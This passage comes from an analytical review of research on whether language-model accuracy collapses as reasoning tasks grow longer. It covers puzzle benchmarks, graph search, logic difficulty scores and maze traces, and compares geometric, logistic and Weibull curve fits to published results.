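Their River Crossing results were very different from the original ones. When the test included only solvable cases, Gemini handled up to 100 pairs with a boat for four. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three. A boat for four makes the puzzle easy because pairs never have to split up. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the pattern repeats, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. With a boat for three, pairs have to separate, and the solver must check who is left with whom. So neither the number of moves nor the number of pairs determines where accuracy collapses in this puzzle.

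Some newer models show similar drops. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles. These included the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, River Crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but often fell by more than 50% beyond a threshold that depended on the task. Developers have released stronger models since, so the thresholds are probably out of date.

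Utsho and colleagues define the threshold as the difficulty at which accuracy falls most steeply. But any curve that falls at a varying rate has a steepest point, so finding one doesn't show that accuracy collapsed. They also propose that genuine reasoning should degrade gradually, while pattern matching should fail abruptly. But they note that a fixed chance of error per move would produce a sharp drop in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi.

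### How the choice of axis makes a cliff

Suppose a model gets each move of the Tower of Hanoi right with probability 0.999, and a single error makes the whole solution wrong. Its accuracy on the full puzzle then falls geometrically with the number of moves, which roughly doubles with each added disk.

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 93.9% |
| 7 | 127 | 88.1% |
| 8 | 255 | 77.5% |
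| 9 | 511 | 60.0% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 35.9% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 12.9% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |

Accuracy declines gently at first as disks are added, falls by nearly 50 points between 9 and 11 disks, and then flattens near zero. Each extra disk squares the accuracy and multiplies the result by 0.999. Squaring hardly changes a number close to 1, but it cuts 0.6 to 0.36 and 0.36 to 0.13.

The same accuracies have no plateau when plotted against moves. Accuracy falls 63 points over the first 1,000 moves, 23 over the next 1,000 and about 9 over the third 1,000. By Utsho and colleagues' definition, the same model's threshold is at about ten disks on the first plot and at the first move on the second.

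The width of the drop is a better test. Under geometric decay with a low error rate per move, accuracy falls from 90% to 10% as the number of moves grows by a factor of about 22, whatever the exact rate. That growth takes about four and a half more disks. A drop over only two or three disks would be too sharp for a fixed error rate per move.

DeepSeek-R1 doesn't show such a drop. With sampling on, it succeeded in 18% of its attempts at eight disks. If the risk of error per move were fixed, its success rate would be 43% at seven disks and 3% at nine. A 3% rate averages less than one success in 25 attempts, so a score of zero at nine disks is not surprising.

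Claude's results are harder to reconcile with a fixed risk. It solved five disks almost every time and, according to Shojaee and colleagues, almost never solved eight. Even if its accuracy at five disks was only 90%, geometric decay would predict 42% at eight. So errors do seem to accelerate, although this evidence comes from one model and one puzzle.

The choice of axis matters much less for River Crossing and Blocks World, where the number of moves grows roughly in proportion to N. But failing River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, doesn't require a threshold either. A model that solved it 5% of the time could have a steady 76% success rate per crossing. The failure does show that a crossing is far harder for these models than a disk move.

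### Searching a graph

In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) wanted a task in which the work doesn't grow exponentially with problem size. They gave models a list of arrows between numbered points and asked for a path from a start to a goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to identify the right first step. Each round extends the search one arrow farther from the start.

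For example, suppose the start leads to A and B, A leads to C, and B leads to the goal. After one round, the search has reached A and B, but either could still be the right choice. The second round reaches the goal through B, so the lookahead is 2. If the start led only to B, the first step would be obvious and the lookahead would be 1, however long the rest of the path was. Lookahead measures how far a solver must search to make the first choice, which can differ greatly from the length of the answer.

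The researchers varied lookahead from 2 to 800 and the number of branches (the arrows leaving the start) from 2 to 16. Every tested model's accuracy eventually fell to zero or close to it, and it fell at smaller lookaheads when there were more branches. For the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, accuracy dropped at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, and earlier with many branches. The larger o3, tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, solved 10% of the problems with two branches and none of the others.

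The effect of branches fits the idea that the total amount of searching matters. If every branch runs about as far as the correct one, searching to a depth of 100 visits about 200 points with two branches and 1,600 with 16. Measured by lookahead alone, the two problems are equally hard. But the larger graph also takes a longer list of arrows to describe, so these results can't separate the effect of extra searching from that of extra reading.

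A further experiment suggests that reading is a large part of the problem. The researchers used chains of up to 1,536 points in which each point leads to just one other, so the models never had to choose between branches. With the arrows listed in shuffled order, models did better than with two branches but still failed on long chains. When the arrows were listed in the order of the path, all the models were nearly perfect. Both versions required the same steps, so the models had trouble finding the next arrow in a shuffled list, much as QwQ failed to find numbers in long Two Sum lists.

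R1's traces provide similar evidence. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 traces in which R1 wrongly concluded that there was no path. In 15 of them, R1 had overlooked an arrow partway along the route, even though the arrow was in the prompt. It then followed the wrong branch without further mistakes and gave up when that branch ended.

The researchers also turned the graphs into proofs. Each arrow became a rule such as "if someone is a cat, then they are a mammal", and the model had to give only the next step. Reasoning models began to fail at lookaheads between 10 and 64, much lower than with the graphs. Their accuracy tended to level off at about 50% with two branches and 25% with four, as guessing would produce.

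Output limits don't explain these failures, because the reasoning models rarely reached their limits and, as in the Apple study, wrote less as lookahead grew. The results show a steep decline in accuracy, but it is less clear whether the drop is sudden. There were only ten problems for each combination of lookahead and branches, and five correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 19% to 81%.

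### A score for logical difficulty

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, make the strongest claim for a threshold. They tested 16 models on logic problems, in which the model had to judge whether a statement was true, false or uncertain, given a set of premises. They report a loss of accuracy in all 16 models, which they compare to water freezing or boiling.

Their measure of difficulty is a weighted count of logical operators and inference steps, or hops:

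score = √(Σ weight × number of uses + 2 × hops)

"And" and "or" have a weight of 1, while "not", "all" and "some" have a weight of 2. "If… then" and "if and only if" have 3, and "either… or, but not both" has 3.5. For example, the premise "every baker who owns a van is busy" contains "all", "and" and "if… then", for a total of 6. The premise "no busy person is on holiday" contains "all", "if… then" and "not", for a total of 7. Concluding that a baker with a van is not on holiday takes two hops, which add 4. The sum is 17, so the score is about 4.1.

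The score isn't independent of how models perform, because the researchers chose the weights that made it correlate most strongly with accuracy on a separate set of problems. They chose the square root in a similar way. Even so, the full score correlates only slightly more strongly with accuracy than hops alone (−0.399 versus −0.370). But it does measure more than the length of a problem. Among problems with about 14 to 18 premises, accuracy fell from 78% in the lowest range of scores to 50% in the highest.

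The claimed transitions are "critical intervals" of the score where accuracy drops sharply. *Logical Phase Transitions* marks one or two for each model as shaded bands on a plot, but it gives no rule for locating them and doesn't test whether a smooth curve would fit as well. The published accuracies, reported for nine groups of problems ordered by score from easiest to hardest, allow a rough check.

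| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 95% | 82% | 84% | 79% | 70% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Gemma3-27B | 93% | 92% | 90% | 84% | 70% | 50% | 51% | 42% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95% | 86% | 87% | 78% | 72% | 60% | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 84% | 72% | 63% | 50% | 40% | 34% | 37% | 33% |

Qwen3-14B comes closest to a collapse. Its accuracy falls 25 points between groups 6 and 7, the largest drop between neighboring groups for any of the 16 models. Gemma3-27B holds up for three groups, then loses about 40 points over the next three. Qwen3-8B has no plateau and loses between 9 and 13 points at each of the first five steps from one group to the next.

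Some of the unevenness is probably chance. If the 1,500 test problems were spread evenly, each group would have about 170, and the gap between two neighboring groups could easily be off by 10 points. The square root also makes late declines look steeper. Going from a score of 4 to 5 adds 9 to the sum under the root, while going from 9 to 10 adds 19, but both steps have the same width on the plot. These numbers support a steady decline toward the 33% expected from guessing, with a plateau at the start for some models, but not a universal phase transition.

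### Counting along a corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a version of the puzzle Sokoban that leaves almost no choice of moves. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Here, each puzzle is a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The solution is to keep moving in one direction, so the model only has to give the right number of moves.

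They tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on corridors of 5 to 100 squares, with 32 attempts at each length. Accuracy was fairly high in short corridors and fell rapidly at intermediate lengths, and the models failed almost completely in long ones. Performance consistently got worse once a solution took more than about 25 moves.

Monti and colleagues explain this result with the second view, although it looks like the third. They suggest that a model has a small chance of losing count at each square, so its chance of success decays geometrically. That would produce a decline, but not much of a plateau. A model that scored 95% at 10 squares would still score 86% at 30 and 60% at 100, far from complete failure. GPT-5-mini's accuracy also had a peak at around 50 squares, which the researchers suspect comes from memorization.

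They then gave GPT-5-mini a planning program to work out the moves, so the model only had to describe the corridor in a formal language. Accuracy still fell with length, but more slowly. The program nearly always ran and returned a valid plan, but often for a corridor of the wrong length. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from reading the map, which the number of moves measures only incidentally.

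The models wrote more as the corridors grew. In correct answers, each extra square added about 30 tokens for GPT-5-mini and 51 for R1. In long corridors, the models often repeated themselves until they reached the limit of about 33,000 tokens. In the graph experiments, by contrast, R1 wrote less on hard problems, so a fall in reasoning tokens isn't a dependable sign that a model has passed its threshold.

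### A plateau without a threshold in difficulty

Accuracy can hold up and then fall quickly even if a model works the same way throughout. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose a formula that produces this pattern, as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. They assume that attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, makes small errors that build up as the text gets longer. They also assume that the model writes a wrong token only when the total error exceeds a certain size. The total rarely gets that large on short tasks, so accuracy stays close to 100% at first.

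If c is the length of the input or output, the formula is

A(c) = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. The parameter r measures the noise per token, and q is roughly the number of different ways to go wrong. Both are fitted to the data. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

A(c) = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

The table compares this curve with geometric decay, with both set to 50% at a length of 100.

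| Length | Accumulated error, q = 2 | Geometric decay |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 84% |
| 50 | 94% | 71% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 16% | 25% |
| 400 | 4% | 6% |

The first curve drops smoothly from 94% to 16% as the length grows fourfold, and the model doesn't start working differently at any particular length. Someone with only a few measurements could easily mistake this decline for a collapse.

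Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including arithmetic, reversing lists and the Tower of Hanoi. They ran about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The formula fitted most results closely, while an alternative with an independent, constant risk of error per output token did not fit well. However, the main formula overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists and failed completely in one case. A version of it in which errors build up more slowly fitted about as well, so the data support the shape of the curve more strongly than the proposed cause.

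## Fourth view: the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty

The first three views differ on the shape of the curve, but in all of them accuracy depends on the number of required steps. In the fourth view, this dependence is unreliable, because models often don't carry out the steps evaluators count and the count misses much of what makes a task hard. Some of the evidence for this view is about the length of reasoning traces, so it is only indirect evidence about required steps.

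### Trace length in mazes

Palod and colleagues tested whether a model writes more when a task needs more work. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network that language models use, to solve mazes by imitating the search algorithm A*. Each training example contained a maze, a log of A*'s run on it, and the shortest path. The log has one entry per A* operation, so its length measures the work required. A model that had learned the algorithm would write logs about as long as A*'s.

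The 500,000 training mazes were networks of corridors without loops. The model solved 80% of new mazes of this kind, and its traces were usually about as long as they should have been. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between the actual and correct trace lengths. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation was only 0.40, probably because a few traces were far too long. These hardly affect a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the lengths.

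On mazes with randomly placed walls, both correlations fell to 0.02, so trace length was unrelated to the work required. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how close a problem is to the training data, not how complex it is.

However, the model solved none of the random-wall mazes, so the result only shows how trace length behaves when a model fails completely, not when it can solve unfamiliar mazes. A second model, trained on random-wall mazes, gives better evidence. It solved between 20% and 62% of the mazes in each of five types. Although this model was fairly capable, the length of its traces matched the required work only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.51 across all five types.

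Palod and colleagues also gave the first model 100 grids with no walls. It solved five, and on some of the easiest it wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. With bad tie-breaking, A* can need about 1,800 operations on an empty grid, and each log entry has five parts. At one token per part, even the longest A* trace for such a grid would be about 9,000 tokens.

Another experiment challenges step counts more seriously. Valmeekam and colleagues gave every maze in the training set the log from a different maze, but kept the correct path. A model trained on these swapped logs solved 83% of corridor mazes, compared with 80% for the model trained on the right logs and 10% for a model trained on paths alone. With random-wall mazes, the swapped logs did much better than the right ones (89% versus 56%). The models trained on swapped logs never produced a trace that was a valid run of A*.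 Writing a trace clearly helped these models, but not because they carried out the counted steps.

Further training that rewarded correct paths raised the accuracy of the model trained on random-wall mazes with the right logs from 56% to 89%, but lowered the share of its correct answers that had a valid trace from 81% to 43%.

Unlike large reasoning models, these models have about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and they learned one task by imitation, with no earlier training on ordinary text. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely consistent results when they trained Qwen3 8B, an existing language model, on the same kinds of data, but it too was imitating A* logs. They argue only that traces do not necessarily mean what they appear to mean. The maze results show that a model can answer correctly without following the procedure whose steps are counted, but they don't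 measure how often reasoning models do this.

### Longer traces on harder tasks

Reasoning models do tend to write more on harder tasks. Ding and colleagues found that the traces behind correct answers generally got longer as the number of executed lines rose, for both QwQ and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025), in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, tested three OpenAI models on 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems, and all three used more tokens on problems rated more difficult.

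The best-known evidence compares models with people. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave human volunteers and reasoning models the same problems, which were of seven types, from arithmetic to puzzles about patterns in colored grids, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. The researchers timed the people and counted the models' tokens. The models used more tokens on problems that took people longer. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation between people's times and DeepSeek-R1's token counts averaged 0.57 within a type of problem and was 0.97 between types.

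The second figure rests on only seven points, so it is less impressive than it looks. A correlation of 0.57 means human time accounts for about a third of the variation in trace length within a type. Some of that could reflect question length, since longer questions take people longer to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) checked this on problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. Question length correlated strongly with human time (0.67), but human time still correlated with gpt-oss-120b's trace length after the researchers controlled for question length.

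In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that the extra tokens may not help the model solve the problem. They changed the length of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning traces on six of the seven types of problem, and in one condition removed the trace entirely. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. They suggest that models write more on hard problems because their training data paired hard problems with long solutions.

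Hu and Wang replied by comparing arithmetic problems that differed in one respect, such as having three numbers instead of two, or requiring a carry. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the harder version got more tokens, though not all the differences were statistically reliable. A habit of writing long answers wouldn't produce this pattern unless the habit depended on fine details of the problem. But this doesn't answer the main point, because trace length can track difficulty closely even on problems that the model could solve without a trace.

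For step counts, the more important limitation is that trace length varies widely between models. *Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 25 models and found about a ninefold range in "verbalization overhead", roughly how wordy a model is for a given amount of work. The overhead was only weakly related to model size. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) told six models to number their steps on the same 100 programming tasks, and the averages still ranged from 5.0 for QwQ to 8.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. A trace can therefore show which tasks are long for a given model, but not how many steps a task requires.

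### Level 3 in 32,000 tokens

At 10 tokens per line, every Level 3 task in LongReasonArena should take at least a million tokens of reasoning. Qwen3-8B could write at most 32,000 tokens, yet it solved 8.5% of these tasks (about 65 of 769).

On the shortest Level 3 task, 32,000 tokens for 100,000 lines is only about a third of a token per line, and on the median task it is about a sixth. The model therefore can't have written out the execution, which contradicts the statement in Ding and colleagues' paper that a model must execute every step correctly to reach the answer.

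They also suggest that the average number of steps a model takes at each level stays proportional to the number of executed lines. This can't be true of Qwen3-8B either. The median Level 3 task executes about 150 times as many lines as the median Level 1 task, so if trace length grew in proportion and still fitted the limit, a typical Level 1 trace would be only about 200 tokens long.

Guessing probably explains some of the correct answers. If a sixth of the tasks were yes-or-no questions with evenly balanced answers, random guessing would score about 8%. The benchmark's filter for easy problems would rarely remove such questions. A model that guesses at random gets all five test inputs right only once in 32 tries, so with two models guessing independently, the filter would keep the problem 94% of the time. The filter works better when one answer is much more common than the other, because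 a model that always gives the common answer will often get all five right.

A model may also use a better algorithm than the one whose steps were counted. Suppose the task is to count the whole numbers up to 100,000 that are divisible by 3 or 5. A simple program that tests every number executes more than 200,000 lines. A model can instead add the 33,333 multiples of 3 to the 20,000 multiples of 5, then subtract the 6,666 numbers it has counted twice. This gives 46,667 in a few dozen tokens.

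The model may also cover many lines in one sentence. "None of the other prices is above 90" can replace thousands of written comparisons, if the model has in fact checked the list. But to fit the median Level 3 task into 32,000 tokens, every ten-token sentence would have to cover about 57 lines. That seems plausible for a long scan with few changes, but not for a calculation in which every line produces a new number that later lines need.

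Two other results suggest that compressed execution isn't the main explanation. When Ding and colleagues extended Qwen3-8B's context window to 128,000 tokens, its Level 3 score rose only to 8.8%, about two more tasks. They conclude that the model cannot sustain long reasoning. The result also fits the idea that the model solves the tasks that have a shortcut and that the longer context doesn't help with the others. Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't a reasoning model and had a limit of 8,000 tokens, still solved 5.9%. Most of what Qwen3-8B achieved at Level 3 may therefore be possible with very little written reasoning.

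GPT-5 is a partial exception. Setting it to high reasoning effort raised its Level 3 score from 27.8% to 33.6%, so longer reasoning helps on at least some of these tasks. But the increase doesn't show that GPT-5 executed more lines, because a model with more time can also find more shortcuts.

People don't seem to follow the reference solution line by line either. Seven computer science students answered 20 Level 1 questions with 75% accuracy, taking an average of four minutes per question. They could look up solutions and use computational tools, but couldn't run code that solved the whole problem. If their questions were typical of the level, at about 1,200 lines each, they would have had to execute five lines per second to follow the reference solutions.

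The line count could still predict average accuracy, since longer executions may offer fewer shortcuts. But it would then roughly indicate how hard it is to find a shortcut, and its relation to accuracy could change if evaluators chose different problems.

### Equal counts, unequal steps

Two tasks can require the same number of steps but differ greatly in difficulty. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) compared logic problems of the same depth that used either standard operators, such as "and" and "or", or newly invented ones. At depth 5, Llama's accuracy was 98.5% with the standard operators and 87.5% with the new ones. If each problem is a chain of five equally risky steps, the error rate per step was about 0.3% with the standard operators and 2.6% with the new ones. At those rates, Llama's 50% horizon would be about 230 steps with the standard operators and 26 with the new ones.

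GPT-4o scored 99.5% on both kinds, but used an average of 141 tokens on the standard problems and 343 on the new ones. It answered the "and" and "or" problems with a single token, "True" or "False". By accuracy alone, the two kinds would seem equally hard for GPT-4o, but by trace length, the new operators seem to have needed more than twice as much work. The step count doesn't reflect this difference for either model.

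In the experiments described earlier, the difficulty of tasks with the same number of steps also depended on the number of branches, the number of values to report and the type of puzzle.

Familiarity can matter even when the kind of step stays the same. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another maze model on 50,000 corridor mazes whose A* logs were between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens long, then tested it on mazes with shorter and longer logs. The last column of the table gives the accuracy expected if every token of the log had the same risk of error. The calculation uses the midpoint of each range, with the risk set to match the result for the training range.

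| Length of A* log | Observed accuracy | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1,000 tokens | 73% | 92% |
| 1,000–3,500 (training range) | 68% | 68% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35% | 52% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16% | 48% |

Accuracy fell as the required work increased, but distance from the training range seems to have mattered too. The model did worse than expected both below and above that range. Just above it, an increase of about 13% in log length cut accuracy by more than half. An evaluator who saw only the last three rows might conclude that accuracy collapses at about 3,500 tokens, but that number comes from the choice of training data.

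Evaluators can control for some of these differences by keeping the kind of step, the number of branches and the amount of stored information fixed while they change the number of steps. Step counts measure difficulty best in tests like these, such as the running sum. Familiarity is harder to control because outsiders rarely know what data a large model was trained on.

### Long traces as a sign of trouble

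In LongReasonArena, traces that ended in wrong answers were much longer than those that ended in right ones. Ding and colleagues noticed that failed traces often went back and forth between wrong results, returned to answers the model had already rejected, and repeated checks without making progress. They call this harmful oscillation and distinguish it from self-correction, where the model finds a specific mistake and moves on. When they had GPT-5 count harmful oscillations in QwQ's traces on Level 1 tasks, failed traces averaged 1.03 and successful ones 0.2.

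Longer traces have more room for oscillation, but length could explain the whole difference only if failed traces were about five times as long. A bigger problem is that the measure isn't independent of the outcome, because going back and forth between wrong results is more likely to count as harmful in a trace that never reaches the right one.

In many subjects, models tend to write more when they get the answer wrong. *Medmarks* (2026) found that models usually did so on medical questions, and *MolecularIQ* (2026) reports the same for its ten best models on chemistry questions. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tests reasoning about what other people believe, errors were concentrated among very long responses, most clearly on the most complex of three benchmarks.

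Token limits contribute to this pattern. A model that gets stuck and runs to the limit produces the longest possible trace and, usually, a wrong answer. In *Medmarks*, one model reached its limit on 13% of attempts, though most models rarely did.

Harder questions would also produce the pattern, because they require longer traces and are more often answered incorrectly. Ballon and colleagues tried to rule this out by controlling for difficulty rating and subject. Each extra 1,000 tokens was still associated with a drop in accuracy of 3.2 points for o1-mini, 2.0 for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.8 for o3-mini at high effort. But they had only four difficulty levels, so each level probably included both easier and harder questions.

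These drops don't mean that cutting a trace short would improve the answer. At high effort, o3-mini used more than twice as many tokens as at medium effort and scored about four points higher. Ballon and colleagues found that more reasoning went with slightly better results across settings, but with worse results across questions at a single setting.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, used a better control by comparing attempts at the same question. On 144 questions about everyday cause and effect, reasoning models' traces were about 39% longer when they failed than when they succeeded. People did not show this pattern, and on visual puzzles their successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, perhaps because they gave up early on some puzzles. The models' results were less consistent on a third task about relations between items, where successful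 traces were longer in one analysis and shorter in another. Each model made only five to eight errors on that task.

Wang had one attempt per model at each question, so the comparison is between different models. Repeated attempts by a single model would show more directly whether it writes more when it is about to fail. Still, the results make it hard to treat trace length as a measure of difficulty, since two attempts at the same question can differ in length because one went wrong.

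### The shortest sufficient prefix

*Thinking Past the Answer* measures difficulty by the shortest opening part of a reasoning trace that is enough for the model to answer correctly. To find it, the researchers split a finished trace at its line breaks. They cut the trace off after each piece, add a sentence that prompts the model to answer at once, and record the result. If the model answers correctly with no trace, the difficulty is zero.

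For example, suppose a trace has 40 pieces, and the model gives a wrong answer after each of the first six, then the right answer after the seventh. The difficulty is 7, regardless of how long the model continues or whether its final answer is right. If the final answer is wrong, the researchers call the extra reasoning harmful overthinking.

On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3's full traces averaged 373 pieces and led to the right answer 58% of the time. Stopping each trace at the first correct prefix would have reduced the average to 30 pieces and raised accuracy to 92%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stopping there would have reduced the average from 126 pieces to 29 and raised accuracy from 56% to 78%.

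These gains aren't available in practice, because finding the right place to stop requires knowing the correct answer. In tests on questions with images, stopping once the model's answer had stayed the same for five pieces cut trace length by about half but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%.

Some prefixes may also give the correct answer by luck. GPQA is multiple choice, and a model that must answer after each of a hundred or more pieces has many chances to pick the right option before settling on another. *Thinking Past the Answer* points out that harmful overthinking was more common on questions without answer options, where luck should play a smaller part. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain most of the cases, but this doesn't show that the model had a sound reason for its first correct answer.

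The paper calls the prefix length an empirical lower bound on the computation a model needs, but it is better to treat this length as an upper bound on the reasoning needed. It shows that one trace contained enough reasoning by a certain point, but the same model might have reached the answer with a shorter, more direct trace.

The main drawback of this measure is that a question's difficulty depends on which model answers it. Qwen3 and InternS1, another open model, had similar average prefix lengths on GPQA (29 and 31 pieces), but on AIME the averages were 30 and 145. These figures don't show whether AIME is about as hard as GPQA or nearly five times as hard.

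The averages may also depend heavily on the questions that a model never gets right. The researchers count the traces for those questions at full length, which for InternS1 on AIME would apply to 28% of the questions. If the published average includes these traces and they are about as long as the model's other traces, they contribute roughly 143 of the average's 145 pieces. Under the same assumptions, such traces account for nearly all of the other three averages. The measure would then mostly reflect how often each model fails, so using it to explain accuracy would be circular.

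### Minimum tokens and lower bounds

An evaluator could instead look for the fewest tokens with which a model can solve a question, by asking for shorter and shorter solutions until it fails. Xue and colleagues did something similar with steps, having models redo programming tasks they had already solved, but in fewer steps. Cutting the steps by 10% to 30% often made no difference on standard tasks but hurt performance considerably on hard ones. The models averaged about six steps per task, so these cuts removed at most about two steps, and only 14 of the 100 tasks were hard. The result suggests that models can spare more steps on easy tasks, but this method still estimates the minimum a particular model needs, not the minimum the task requires.

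A mathematical lower bound could apply to every model of a certain kind. The simplest bound comes from the length of the answer. A model that has to list the moves for a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi must write 1,023 moves, whatever it does beforehand. This bound doesn't help with Two Sum, where the answer is two positions.

For short answers, a bound depends on how much a model can calculate for each token it writes. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, one after another, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to write the next token. This is more restrictive than the total amount of arithmetic, since a model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion operations per token, far more than most million-line programs require.

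Suppose a model has 40 layers and each can carry out one step that depends on the step before. A chain of 100,000 such steps would then take at least 2,500 tokens, far fewer than the million that Ding and colleagues' estimate implies. That would fit easily within Qwen3-8B's limit. The estimate of 10 tokens per line may describe how models usually write, but it isn't a theoretical minimum.

Even the lower figure assumes that the steps have to happen in order. In a running sum they don't, because a model can add pairs of numbers at the same time, then pairs of the results, so 1,000 numbers take only ten rounds. Proving a lower bound for a task requires ruling out every such reorganization, which is hard for much the same reason that κ is hard to compute.

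## Which curve the data support

Even where the number of required steps tracks difficulty, an evaluator needs a curve to predict how a model will do on tasks much shorter or longer than those she tested. Curves that nearly coincide over the range she tested can differ widely outside it.

### Four formulas

In all four formulas, A is accuracy and n is the number of required steps. The straight line starts at c and falls by m for each tenfold increase in n. Geometric decay has one adjustable number, the hazard rate λ. The logistic curve looks like a falling S on a logarithmic axis, with the 50% horizon h at its center and a steepness β. The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long people and machines last, and has a length scale s and a shape k. Its hazard rate falls with length if k is below 1, rises if k is above 1, and is constant if k = 1, which gives geometric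 decay.

| Curve | Formula | Very short tasks | Very long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | A = c − m × log₁₀(n) | accuracy passes 100% | accuracy passes 0% |
| Geometric decay | A = exp(−λn) | doubling the steps doubles the failures | doubling the steps squares the accuracy |
| Logistic | A = 1 / (1 + (n/h)^β) | doubling the steps multiplies failures by 2^β | doubling the steps divides accuracy by 2^β |
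| Weibull | A = exp(−(n/s)^k) | doubling the steps multiplies failures by 2^k | doubling the steps raises accuracy to the power 2^k |

Ding and colleagues report that GPT-5 scores 84.2%, 48.3% and 27.8% on the three levels of LongReasonArena, whose median tasks take 1,197, 30,683 and 183,628 lines. When these scores are plotted against the logarithm of the line count, a straight line through the first and last points falls by 26 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines. It gives 48% at the middle level, almost exactly GPT-5's score.

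The same straight line reaches 100% near 300 lines and 0% near 2 million. Level 1 starts at 100 lines, where the straight line would exceed 100%, so the relationship must curve even within the benchmark's range.

The next table extends all four curves. The line, the logistic curve and the Weibull curve all pass through GPT-5's Level 1 and Level 3 scores. Geometric decay can match only one score, here the Level 1 score.

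| Executed lines | GPT-5 | Straight line | Logistic | Weibull | Geometric decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | | 138% | 98.5% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| 100 | | 112% | 95% | 94% | 99% |
| 1,197 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 30,683 | 48% | 48% | 49% | 53% | 1% |
| 183,628 | 28% | 28% | 28% | 28% | 0% |
| 1 million | | 9% | 14% | 8% | 0% |
| 10 million | | −17% | 5% | 0.2% | 0% |

GPT-5's scores, like o1's, rule out geometric decay with a single error rate for the whole benchmark. The Weibull curve misses the Level 2 score by 5 points, about three times the sampling error for 908 tasks. This is mild evidence against the curve, though using one median to represent a whole level could account for a point or two of the gap. The line and the logistic curve both fit well. They differ by less than 2 points at Level 2, and distinguishing them there would require roughly 3,500 answers to unrelated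 questions.

### How geometric decay can add up to a straight line

Accuracy could still decay geometrically on each problem, even though a single error rate doesn't fit the data. If error rates differ widely between problems, average accuracy can be nearly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps. The following calculation only illustrates this possibility, since nobody has measured error rates for the individual problems in LongReasonArena.

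Suppose that a model's accuracy on each problem is exp(−λn) as the inputs get longer, and that λ is different for each problem. Suppose also that the values of λ are spread evenly in logarithm between a low rate a and a high rate b. As many problems then have an error rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Averaging over the problems gives

A(n) = [1 / ln(b/a)] × ∫ₐᵇ (e^(−λn) / λ) dλ

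Replacing λn by a new variable u turns this into

A(n) = [E₁(an) − E₁(bn)] / ln(b/a)

where E₁(x) is the exponential integral, the area under e^(−u)/u from x to infinity. For small x, E₁(x) is close to −ln(x) − 0.577, and for large x it is close to zero. When n lies well between 1/b and 1/a, an is small and bn is large, so

A(n) ≈ [−ln(an) − 0.577] / ln(b/a)

This is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of n, with a slope of −1/log₁₀(b/a) per decade. For example, if a is one error in a million steps and b is one in a hundred, b/a is 10,000, or four decades, so the slope is −25 percentage points per decade, close to GPT-5's.

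| Steps | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 44% |
| 100,000 | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% |

At 10,000 steps, the model nearly always solves problems with a per-step error rate far below 1 in 10,000 and nearly always fails those with a rate far above it. With each tenfold increase in steps, the model starts to fail about another quarter of the problems. The pooled curve flattens as it approaches 100% and 0%, so it is not exactly a straight line.

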